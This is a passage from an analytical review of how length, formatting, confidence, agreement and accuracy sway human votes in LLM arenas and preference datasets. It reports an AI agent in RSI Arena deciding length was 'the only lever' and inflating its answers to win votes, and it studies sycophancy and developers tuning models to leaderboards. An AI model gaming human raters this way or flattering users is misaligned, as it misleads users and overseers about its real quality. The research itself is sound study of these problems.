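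The effects of length and formatting also vary widely between situations. Among answers shorter than the median, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, for a win rate of 59%. Among longer answers, it raised them by only 6.3%. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when the user voted after a single exchange and by 3.1% after a longer conversation. But users decide whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or better answers to begin with.

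### Small effects, large moves

Even so, the joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Effects of two or three percentage points can move models this far because a model's style is similar in every battle and many models have nearly the same rating.

Arena ratings conventionally use a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. An 11% rise in the odds equals 400 × log₁₀(1.11), or about 18 points. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) rates 13 models in another arena, and those in third to seventh place are within 16 points of each other. If the coefficient reflects a real effect of bold text, a model that consistently used one standard deviation more bold text than its rivals could overtake several of them without being better at anything else.

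### Do other arenas agree?

For *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same base model. Visitors to a conference and a website then voted for the answers they preferred. In a second stage, the agents received the votes on their own models, trained the models further and submitted them to a new round of voting. The style coefficients come from 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second.

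The next table shows the coefficients from all three projects as win rates for a response that is one standard deviation ahead. The last row sums the four coefficients before converting them, so it describes a response that is ahead on all four at once.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Compar:IA, joint | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 59.7% |
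| Lists | 50.8% | 50.4% | 57.3% | 55.5% |
| Headers | 50.6% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Bold text | 50.5% | 52.6% | 55.6% | 49.8% |
| All four | 58.0% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 67.4% |

The columns use different scales. Huang and colleagues followed LMSYS in using relative differences, while Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference in tokens or counts. A standard deviation also depends on which models are competing. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, one assistant's median answer was 61 tokens and another's was 519, so the typical length gap there was probably larger than in an arena of commercial products. That could explain some of the higher win rates.

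The ranking of the features is unstable too. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, bold text had a larger estimated effect than length, but in the second it had none. The margins of error are wide because there were so few votes. The first-stage coefficient for length, for example, was 0.169, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370. The features also overlap, which adds to the uncertainty, although their combined effect hardly changed between the stages. The results are better evidence that voters favour long, formatted answers than of which feature they favour.

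Length appears to matter much more in simple counts. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. The share rose from 57% when the answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. In Scale AI's arena, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. These counts don't separate the effect of length from the effects of everything that comes with it, including formatting, extra detail and the general strength of the models that write long answers.

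### Bias or completeness?

Voters may prefer a longer answer even when a shorter one would serve them just as well. This is a bias, and style control removes it by holding length constant. But a longer answer may also win because it covers something the shorter one leaves out, and style control then discounts part of what made it better. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of an answer that becomes both longer and better by explaining its reasoning step by step.

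Several findings suggest that voters value completeness rather than length itself. Length matters much more among short answers, which makes sense if short answers often omit something and long ones rarely do, although a bias toward length could also weaken as answers get longer. In *RSI Arena*, 21% of the answers from the lowest-rated assistant of the first stage were under 150 characters, and many of those may well have been inadequate.

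Voters on Compar:IA also seem to care whether formatting suits the task. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. Bold text helped in explanations, summaries and advice but had no clear effect in translations, where there is usually nothing to emphasise. The requests were sorted into tasks only roughly, by keyword, but a general taste for decoration would not obviously produce this pattern. Bold text is part of an answer's quality if it helps a reader find the main point, and Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned.

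Tone raises the same difficulty. In 2025 Arena extended style control to emoji and sentiment, using a language model to label each response's tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which could reflect a weakness for flattery. But very negative responses also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably, according to Arena, because users had asked for insults with prompts such as "Roast me". Adjusting for tone in those cases penalises a model for doing what the user wanted.

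It can be misleading to read a regression coefficient as a measure of what users like. In Scale AI's regression, answers that took longer to load won more often, though hardly anyone enjoys waiting. Scale AI suggests that users take the delay as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that an unmeasured factor could explain the result.

One way to test style control is to compare the adjusted ranking with measures of ability that do not depend on votes. If presentation were unrelated to ability, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to those measures. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with seven sets of benchmark scores:

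| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
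| Aider Polyglot (code) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and joint control lowered it on six. None of the changes is statistically clear, and the seven drops are not independent evidence, because the benchmarks test many of the same models. *RSI Arena* also found a small drop across its ten assistants, where benchmark progress correlated at 0.73 with the plain human ratings in the first stage and at 0.72 with the style-controlled ones.

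So there is no sign that style control makes a ranking a better measure of ability, but this does not prove that style control removes quality. A company with the resources to build a capable model can also tune its style, so style could correlate with ability even if annotators' preference for it were only a bias. Benchmarks usually test whether an answer is right, not whether a person found it clear or complete, so they are a poor measure of any quality that length might add.

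An adjusted ranking that looks more sensible isn't necessarily more accurate. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people who follow AI would find the new order more believable because of other rankings they have seen. The broad benchmark index had no score for either model, so it couldn't be used to check their new positions. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is sensible as long as nobody knows how much of the difference is due to bias.

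Experiments with edited responses could settle whether length and formatting decide the choice. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of both. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment. Formatting would be easier to test than length, since a program can remove bolding without changing the words.

### When a developer aims for the vote

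A developer who knows what voters like can supply it in every answer. If the joint Compar:IA coefficients were causal, a model whose answers were one standard deviation ahead on length, lists, headers and bold text would gain about 46 rating points. In Scale AI's arena, that gain would move the tenth-highest score up to fourth.

Something like this happened in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, but the version people could download was a different one. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised to change its rules (both statements are quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had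 labelled the model as experimental, and LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out.

LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that Llama 4 consistently gave longer and more formatted answers in these, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the ordinary version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. In Scale AI's arena, the ordinary version came last of 13 models before style control and 12th after it.

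The two versions may have differed in ways other than style, so the drop does not measure the effect of style alone. Still, the experimental version fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for formatting, emoji and tone. The original four-feature adjustment would have missed emoji and tone. This is a general weakness of style control, since a developer can always look for a feature that voters like and the regression does not yet include.

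Arena's current policy, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is to remove a model if its public release differs from the version tested before launch. Companies can still tune the public model for votes, and they may also test several unreleased variants anonymously. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to data let some developers overfit their models to the arena.

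The second stage of *RSI Arena* shows how readily this happens when a model's developer learns from votes. Nobody told the agents that voters favoured length, but one of them concluded that it was "the only lever" and rewrote its system prompt and training answers to produce longer responses. The median response from the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, the assistant went from 207 rating points below a reference model from NVIDIA to 35 points below, though its benchmark results barely improved.

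Some of that gain may be real, because a 61-token answer often leaves out things a user needs, and the benchmarks would not necessarily detect the improvement from a longer one. Ratings could also improve without longer answers. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points on the reference model while its answers stayed about the same length. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer length from 519 tokens to 305, and its rating stayed level with the reference model's.

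### Is "dominate" the right word?

LMSYS called length "the dominant style factor", meaning that it mattered more than headers, lists and bold text. That did not hold in the first stage of *RSI Arena* or in the joint regression on the French votes. None of these regressions includes a score for accuracy or helpfulness, so they cannot show that length dominates the whole choice. Each model's estimated strength reflects both the quality of its answers and any habits of style that the regression does not measure.

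*RSI Arena* allows a rough comparison of ratings with and without style control. Without it, the first-stage assistants were spread over 365 rating points, so the best should beat the worst about 89% of the time. With it, the spread was 208 points, or about 77%. By this estimate, style accounts for a large part of the differences between these assistants, though more than half of the spread remains. The estimate probably overstates the effect of style, because the adjustment will also have removed some of the effect of completeness. On Compar:IA, adding length to a regression that already included the models' strengths and formatting raised the share of votes classified correctly from 63.5% to 63.7%.

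Length and formatting influence individual votes but don't dominate them. A typical difference in one feature changes the chance that an answer is preferred by a few percentage points, and the effect is larger when one answer is very short or ahead on every feature. Length and formatting can still decide which of two similar models ranks higher, because a small effect repeated over thousands of votes is enough to separate them. When a reward model is trained on such votes, the same effect is present in every batch of its training data.

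## How much does accuracy count against confidence and agreement?

The arena results on length and formatting do not show how much voters mind a wrong answer. An annotator who picks a faulty response over a correct one may care little about errors, or may have missed this one. More time, expertise or a fact-checking tool would help annotators who miss errors, but would not change the choices of those who notice the errors and prefer the faulty response anyway.

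Suppose two responses differ only in that one contains an error. An annotator notices it with probability d, and a noticed error shifts the log-odds of their choice by a weight w. An unnoticed error has no effect, so on average

effective weight ≈ w × d.

If an error has a weight of w = 1.0 and annotators notice it with probability d = 0.3, it counts for 0.3 on average. A style difference with a weight of 0.4 counts for more because everybody sees it. The correct response wins 73% of votes when the annotator notices the error and 50% when they don't, or 57% overall. The better-styled response in an otherwise equal pair wins 60%. If the faulty response is also the better-styled one, it wins about 53% of votes, even though an annotator who saw every error would choose the correct response 65% of the time.

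The product is an approximation that overstates the effect of large weights. If we raise w to 5, the correct response still wins only 65% of the time, because the annotator sees no error in 70% of cases and has to guess. Annotators may also suspect errors in a share f of correct responses, which would lower the effective weight to about w × (d − f).

Researchers can't tell from choices alone whether annotators give errors little weight (low w) or often miss them (low d). A weight of 0.3 on errors that everyone notices also produces a win rate of 57%. To separate the two, researchers have to measure detection directly, or point out the errors and see whether judgments change.

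### Errors in confident prose

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made an early attempt to compare overall judgments with specific errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models of that time. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, including false facts, misrepresentation of the request, repetition, irrelevance and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

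Hosking and colleagues then predicted the quality ratings from the errors with a lasso, a regression that sets the weakest weights to zero. Refusals lowered the ratings most. False facts and misrepresentation of the request lowered them much less. Four error types, including harmful content, got a weight of zero, but they were also the rarest, at under 1% of texts, so this is weak evidence that they don't affect ratings.

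Annotators can spot a refusal at a glance, but they may need to run a search to find a false fact. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect. Poor detection could therefore explain the low weight on facts as well as indifference could.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested how well crowdworkers detect errors. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex language. Crowdworkers labelled errors in 1,500 of the resulting responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals. The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers'.

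| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' labels | Researchers' labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The ratio is a rough detection rate, assuming that the crowdworkers' labels were all correct and the researchers' sample was typical. By this measure, crowdworkers noticed about one factual error in five in ordinary responses and fewer than one in ten in assertive ones. If they minded the errors they noticed equally, an error in an assertive response would count against it about a sixth as much as the same error in a cautious response.

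These figures are fragile because the researchers checked about 60 responses per instruction, so each percentage rests on 6 to 15 errors. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. A single annotator probably notices more than the ratio suggests, because Hosking and colleagues combined several crowdworkers' labels by majority. If four people each notice 30% of errors independently, their combined labels will catch only about 22%. But these crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The people who gave overall ratings were not, and may have noticed even fewer errors.

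Raters also gave higher overall scores to responses that sounded more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Good responses may sound more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues point out, so the correlation doesn't show that raters like confidence for its own sake. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusal had lowered ratings more than any other error in the first experiment.

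Another result favours detection as the explanation. Crowdworkers who went through the error checklist before rating overall quality gave ratings that tracked almost every type of error more closely. The checklist may have helped them notice errors, but it may also have taught them which errors they were supposed to care about.

### Catching errors when asked to look

In later experiments, researchers asked people directly whether an AI answer was right, so people should have caught errors at close to their best rate. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-5. In seven of the answers, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning before it intact. They sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length.

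| Answer length | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −4.0 points |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | +35.3 points |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | +10.2 points |

The last column corresponds to d − f. For short answers it is slightly below zero, so the participants' verdicts were no guide to whether the answer was right. Friedman and colleagues suggest that some explanation helps people think, while a long one adds to the load on memory. But the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, with only two or three per length, and the medium ones may just have been easier to recognize as wrong. The 95% intervals for wrong answers are also wide: 13% to 42% for short, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. The low overall detection rate is better supported than the advantage of medium length.

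Programmers show a similar weakness. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), they judged machine-written statements of what a piece of code should guarantee, and recognised correct statements much better than incorrect ones. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect statement and 97 to wrongly accept one. For correct statements, right and wrong verdicts took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). Spotting errors therefore seems to take effort, which annotators with a long queue have reason to avoid. But telling them to slow down might not be enough, because many participants spent time confirming an error they already suspected.

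Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested whether a displayed confidence level changes what people believe. They showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or dosing a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were badly wrong, because they recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied instead of dividing, or gave five times the usual starting dose. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was correct.

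Participants viewed the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, then rated accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The arbitrary label therefore changed perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, the same as the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Both effects are small, and the more important finding may be that ratings depended so little on whether the answer was true.

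Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been correct. Before this, participants trusted correct answers 0.08 standard deviations more than incorrect ones. Afterwards the gap was 1.94 standard deviations, and the confidence indicators no longer had a clear effect on trust. They evidently cared a great deal about accuracy but had mostly failed to recognize it.

The jump probably overstates how much people care about accuracy in ordinary use, because telling them an answer is wrong and then asking for a new rating makes correctness hard to ignore. Trusting one answer is also different from choosing between two. To measure how much accuracy counts in preferences, researchers could take pairs where accuracy conflicts with confidence or agreement and have annotators judge them with and without a verified list of errors. The change in their choices would show how much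 of the problem comes from failing to notice errors.

### Accuracy in arena votes

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much accuracy counts in real preferences. The researchers analysed 128,317 English-language battles from Arena, held in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, score every response for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and they measured thirteen features of style, including length, lists, tables, links and tone.

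Their regression differs from style control in two ways. It includes accuracy, and it lets tastes vary between users. The value of a response to a particular user is

value = style features × the user's tastes + model effect − a × L(s).

Here s is the accuracy score, L(s) is what an average user loses when a response scores s instead of 10, and a is how heavily this user weighs accuracy, with an average of 1. The regression estimates a separate loss for each score and requires only that a lower score never helps, so the step from 10 to 9 can matter more or less than the step from 3 to 2. The model effect accounts for whatever else makes one AI model more popular than another. Arena records too few linked votes to estimate each person's tastes, so the regression estimates their average and spread across the population.

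The next table shows the estimated losses, converted into the chance that an average user prefers a perfect response from the same model with the same style.

| Accuracy score | Share of responses | Loss compared with a 10 | Win rate of a 10 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% | 0.13 | 53% |
| 8 | 9% | 0.24 | 56% |
| 7 | 4% | 0.29 | 57% |
| 6 | 5% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.76 | 68% |
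| 3 | 3% | 1.3 | 79% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 4% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 0 | 1% | 5.2 | 99% |

The remaining 40% of responses scored 10. A 10 beats a 7 in only 57% of votes, but a 7 beats a 3 in 73%. Users strongly reject bad answers but only slightly prefer perfect answers to good ones.

A response that was one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.39. This almost exactly offsets the loss for a score of 6, so an average user would be about equally likely to choose a perfect response or one that scored 6 and was a standard deviation longer. Voters favoured longer responses even with judged accuracy held constant, so they did not prefer them merely because longer answers are more often right, though greater completeness could still explain the preference.

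Fradkin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy had the largest effect on choice, and the table supports this. Combining the losses with the share of responses at each score gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, about twice the weight for length. Most of that variation comes from the roughly 15% of responses that scored 3 or less.

Confident wording made little difference on average. The researchers had another language model mark responses as assertive or tentative. Against an otherwise identical response, an assertive one won about 49% of votes and a tentative one about 48%. Users varied a good deal, but there is no sign that they generally prefer confidence. This fits the idea that confidence helps a faulty response mainly by making its errors harder to notice.

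Accuracy counted for less on prompts whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. When a prompt was one standard deviation further in that direction, the win rate of an answer rated 10 for accuracy against one rated 7 fell from 57% to 54%.

Users seem to differ widely in how much they value accuracy. In the main analysis, 16% gave it no weight, and the user at the 75th percentile weighed it 1.6 times as heavily as average. That share is partly due to the assumption that nobody prefers errors. When the researchers dropped this assumption, the regression fitted about as well, with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. A version with three groups of users fitted better than either. It put 35% of users near zero weight, 48% at a fifth of the average weight and 17% at 5.3 times the average.

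Missed errors would produce a similar pattern. The analysis treats every vote as coming from a new person, so someone who misses an error today and catches one tomorrow looks the same as two people with different values. The 17% with a very high weight on accuracy may care unusually deeply about it, or they may have happened to know the answer. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes between one vote and the next.

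### Can both findings be right?

Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors count for little, while Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy counts for more than anything else they measured. These findings conflict much less than they seem to, because the two groups counted different things as errors.

Hosking's crowdworkers marked only whether a response contained any factual error, so a wrong detail and a wholly false answer got the same label. If most of the errors were minor, we would expect a low average weight from the upper half of Fradkin's table. The two projects also classified failures to answer differently. Hosking and colleagues counted them as refusals, the type with the largest weight. GLM 5.2 was instructed to give 0 or 1 to a response that fails to address a factual question, so some of what counted as refusal in 2023 counts as inaccuracy in 2026.

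Arena voters were also better placed to notice errors than Hosking's crowdworkers, who judged answers to other people's requests. Arena users write their own prompts, often know something about the subject, and can run the code they asked for.

The losses Fradkin reports are effective weights, which combine how much users mind an error with how often they notice it. Both probably rise as errors get worse. One response that scored 0 claimed to have watched a YouTube video and invented the moment when a certain player came up to bat, which the user could disprove by opening the video. The small loss between 10 and 7 could mean that users forgive minor errors or that they don't notice them, and we can't tell which from the votes.

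This matters more as models improve. Fradkin and colleagues collected answers to nearly 5,000 prompts from ten models, most released in 2025, and 82% of the responses scored 7 or more for accuracy. When two responses are both in that range, a difference in accuracy raises the more accurate one's win rate with an average user to 57% at most, a smaller effect than that of one standard deviation of length. When both models are usually right, it will be hard to tell from votes which is right more often.

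### What depends on the grader

These results depend on the accuracy of GLM 5.2's scores, so Fradkin and colleagues checked them by having Claude Opus 4.8 score both responses in 1,400 battles. They grouped the scores into low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and estimated that the two graders put 81% of responses in the same group. Claude gave high scores to 91% of the responses that GLM scored high. Of the responses that GLM scored in the middle, Claude put only 46% in the middle and scored 37% high. One or both graders often gave the two responses in a battle the same score. When neither did, they agreed on which response was better 84% of the time.

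Random grading errors make accuracy look less important than it is, for the reasons given earlier for noisy criteria. The problem should be worst in the middle of the scale, so the true losses there may be larger than the table shows. But if GLM 5.2 misses the same subtle errors that voters miss, the regression would overstate how much accuracy counts, because low scores would go mostly to responses with errors that are easy to see. A second language model is a weak check on this, because it may miss the same errors.

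The score also covers more than facts. For creative prompts with nothing to verify, the grader judged whether the response was consistent and followed the instructions, both of which voters can easily see. A study using only factual questions, graded by human experts, could show how much of the loss at low scores remains.

The raw votes give a less striking result than the regression but don't depend on its assumptions. In battles where the two responses got different accuracy scores and the user did not reject both, the more accurate response won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. When the scores fell into different groups, it won 64% of the time.

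### Does agreeing with the user win?

Accuracy can also conflict with agreement. When a user states a false belief, a response can correct it or go along with it. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model sycophantic.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether sycophancy originates in human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the preferred response in 71.3% of new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

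No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. The ranking slightly overstates the effect of agreement, because the figure for matching beliefs combines two overlapping features, one for beliefs the user stated and one for those they implied.

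In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They showed crowdworkers two responses, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable response did not flatter them. Those who chose it were probably persuaded by it, which makes this another case of annotators failing to detect an error.

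### When the user is right

A response should confirm a user's belief when it is true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore considered whether the user's claim was valid when assessing agreement. A language model identified the claims in each prompt, judged their validity, and scored how far each response agreed with them, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts on about 92% of test items.

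The researchers applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. They define the gap as the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. The table's last column leaves out pairs with equal agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Agreed less | Gap | More agreeable response won |
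|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

When one response was more agreeable than the other, annotators in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured it at the same rate. The two datasets' gaps differ only because Chatbot Arena had more ties. Community Alignment had more ties and a weaker preference for the more agreeable response.

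Bhattacharjee and colleagues then divided the pairs by the kind of claim the user had made. Some of their gaps, in percentage points, were:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

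In HH-RLHF, annotators favoured agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral claims. Agreeing with a valid claim is accurate, so part of the apparent preference for agreement in this dataset is a preference for accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the common explanation of sycophancy, that annotators generally prefer flattery.

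Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well. Its largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid, where agreement is least appropriate. That gap may be imprecise, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category that small would have a margin of error of around 13 points, but it would still be clearly positive. Votes also favoured agreement more on high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than on lower-stakes ones (7.8), whereas in HH-RLHF the gap fell from 12.5 points on lower-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones.

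The datasets used different procedures, which may explain some of the contrast. Arena voters judge responses to their own messages, and a user who makes an invalid claim usually believes it. The response that agrees with the claim therefore looks accurate to that user, who would choose it even if they cared only about accuracy. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have judged responses less by personal liking.

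Unlike the estimates from Sharma's regression, these gaps are not adjusted for length, helpfulness or anything else, so they are not implicit weights. The more agreeable response may also have been the more useful one. Together, the two projects provide evidence of a modest preference for agreement that depends heavily on who is judging and what the user has claimed.

### Agreement that people overlook

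Agreement can be hard to recognise in emotional support. A response to someone who is angry with a friend can comfort them, suggest another view of the quarrel, or confirm that the friend behaved badly. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call these soothing, reframing and endorsing. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models then scored the responses.

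Both roles made the responses more soothing. The friend endorsed 0.21 standard deviations more than the version without a role and reframed slightly less. The therapist reframed 0.22 standard deviations more and endorsed less. Most of the friend's extra endorsement was calm agreement with the user's account of events or judgment of other people, with no rise in emotional intensity.

Chi and colleagues asked 94 adults to evaluate 90 of the responses. For each one, the participants looked for specific behaviours and rated how helpful it was from 0 to 4. By majority vote, they detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). They also reported endorsement in 14% of the cases where both annotators had found none. Their detection was better than that of factual errors in Hosking's experiment, but they had a list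 of what to look for, which someone giving only a single preference does not have.

The helpfulness ratings hardly differed, at 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the response without a role. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot in evaluation by preference. They are right that a developer would not notice the difference in behaviour from the ratings, but similar ratings do not show that people are indifferent to endorsement. In the full set of responses, the friend agreed with the user's account of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Even if every rater noticed the extra agreement and took off a full point each time, the friend's average would fall by only 0.13, well within the half-point difference that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent.

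Endorsement also isn't always a mistake, since some people who complain of unfair treatment have been treated unfairly. The two clinically trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing), and the researchers did not measure whether it harmed anyone. When a response contains a factual error, a developer can show annotators the correct answer and see whether they change their minds. But a Reddit post gives only one side of a quarrel, so even an expert who notices the endorsement may be unable to tell whether it was deserved.

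## What wins when helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm?

When a user asks for something dangerous or offensive, a response that complies is usually more helpful and one that refuses is usually safer. An annotator's choice between them is evidence of how they weigh helpfulness against safety. In large preference datasets, the outcome depends heavily on where the judgments come from. Arena voters mostly prefer the response that complies, while annotators in safety projects mostly prefer the refusal.

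### Which principle wins?

Buyl and colleagues treated each choice as favoring some principles over others, and used GPT-4o to judge which response better followed each principle. Their 21 principles come from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draw up rules for a chatbot with public input. They range from "be helpful" and "be obedient" to "avoid harm" and "reject cruelty".

Only 15% to 20% of pairs were conflicts, where some principles favored one response and some favored the other. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference. In one conflict from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé and get a job as a lawyer. One response asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other offers to help fix the résumé. The annotator chose the first. According to GPT-4o, that response better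 followed "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good", while the second better followed "be helpful" and "be non-threatening".

Buyl and colleagues call the share of conflicts that one principle wins against another its supremacy. If annotators sided with "avoid harm" in 70 of its 100 conflicts with "be helpful", its supremacy would be 0.7, and that of "be helpful" 0.3. Since 21 principles make 210 such comparisons, the researchers also fitted a single priority weight, w, for each principle:

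P(annotator sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to principles instead of responses. A supremacy of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. Principles that often conflict have more weight in the fit.

In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the principles with the highest priority were "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty". "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked near the bottom. No principle won all its conflicts. It is unsurprising that helpfulness ranked low, because Anthropic had asked these crowdworkers which response was more harmful, and the more helpful answer to a harmful request is often the more harmful one.

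Unlike the implicit weights in a regression, these priorities don't account for the size of each difference, because GPT-4o recorded only which response followed a principle better. Two responses can differ slightly in helpfulness on almost any prompt, but when they differ on "reject conspiracy theories", one of them may endorse a conspiracy theory. Annotators could side with that principle more often than with helpfulness just because its violations are more blatant.

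The method also credits every principle on the winning side. The résumé choice counts as four wins because two principles each beat two others. "Avoid professional advice" gets as much credit as "prioritize common good", though the annotator may just have disliked helping with a fraud. *DecipherPref*, the early study of AI summaries, had the same weakness. The HH-RLHF test set also has only 2,354 pairs, so the ranking of 21 principles is based on roughly 350 to 470 conflicts.

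### How far to trust GPT-4o's judgments

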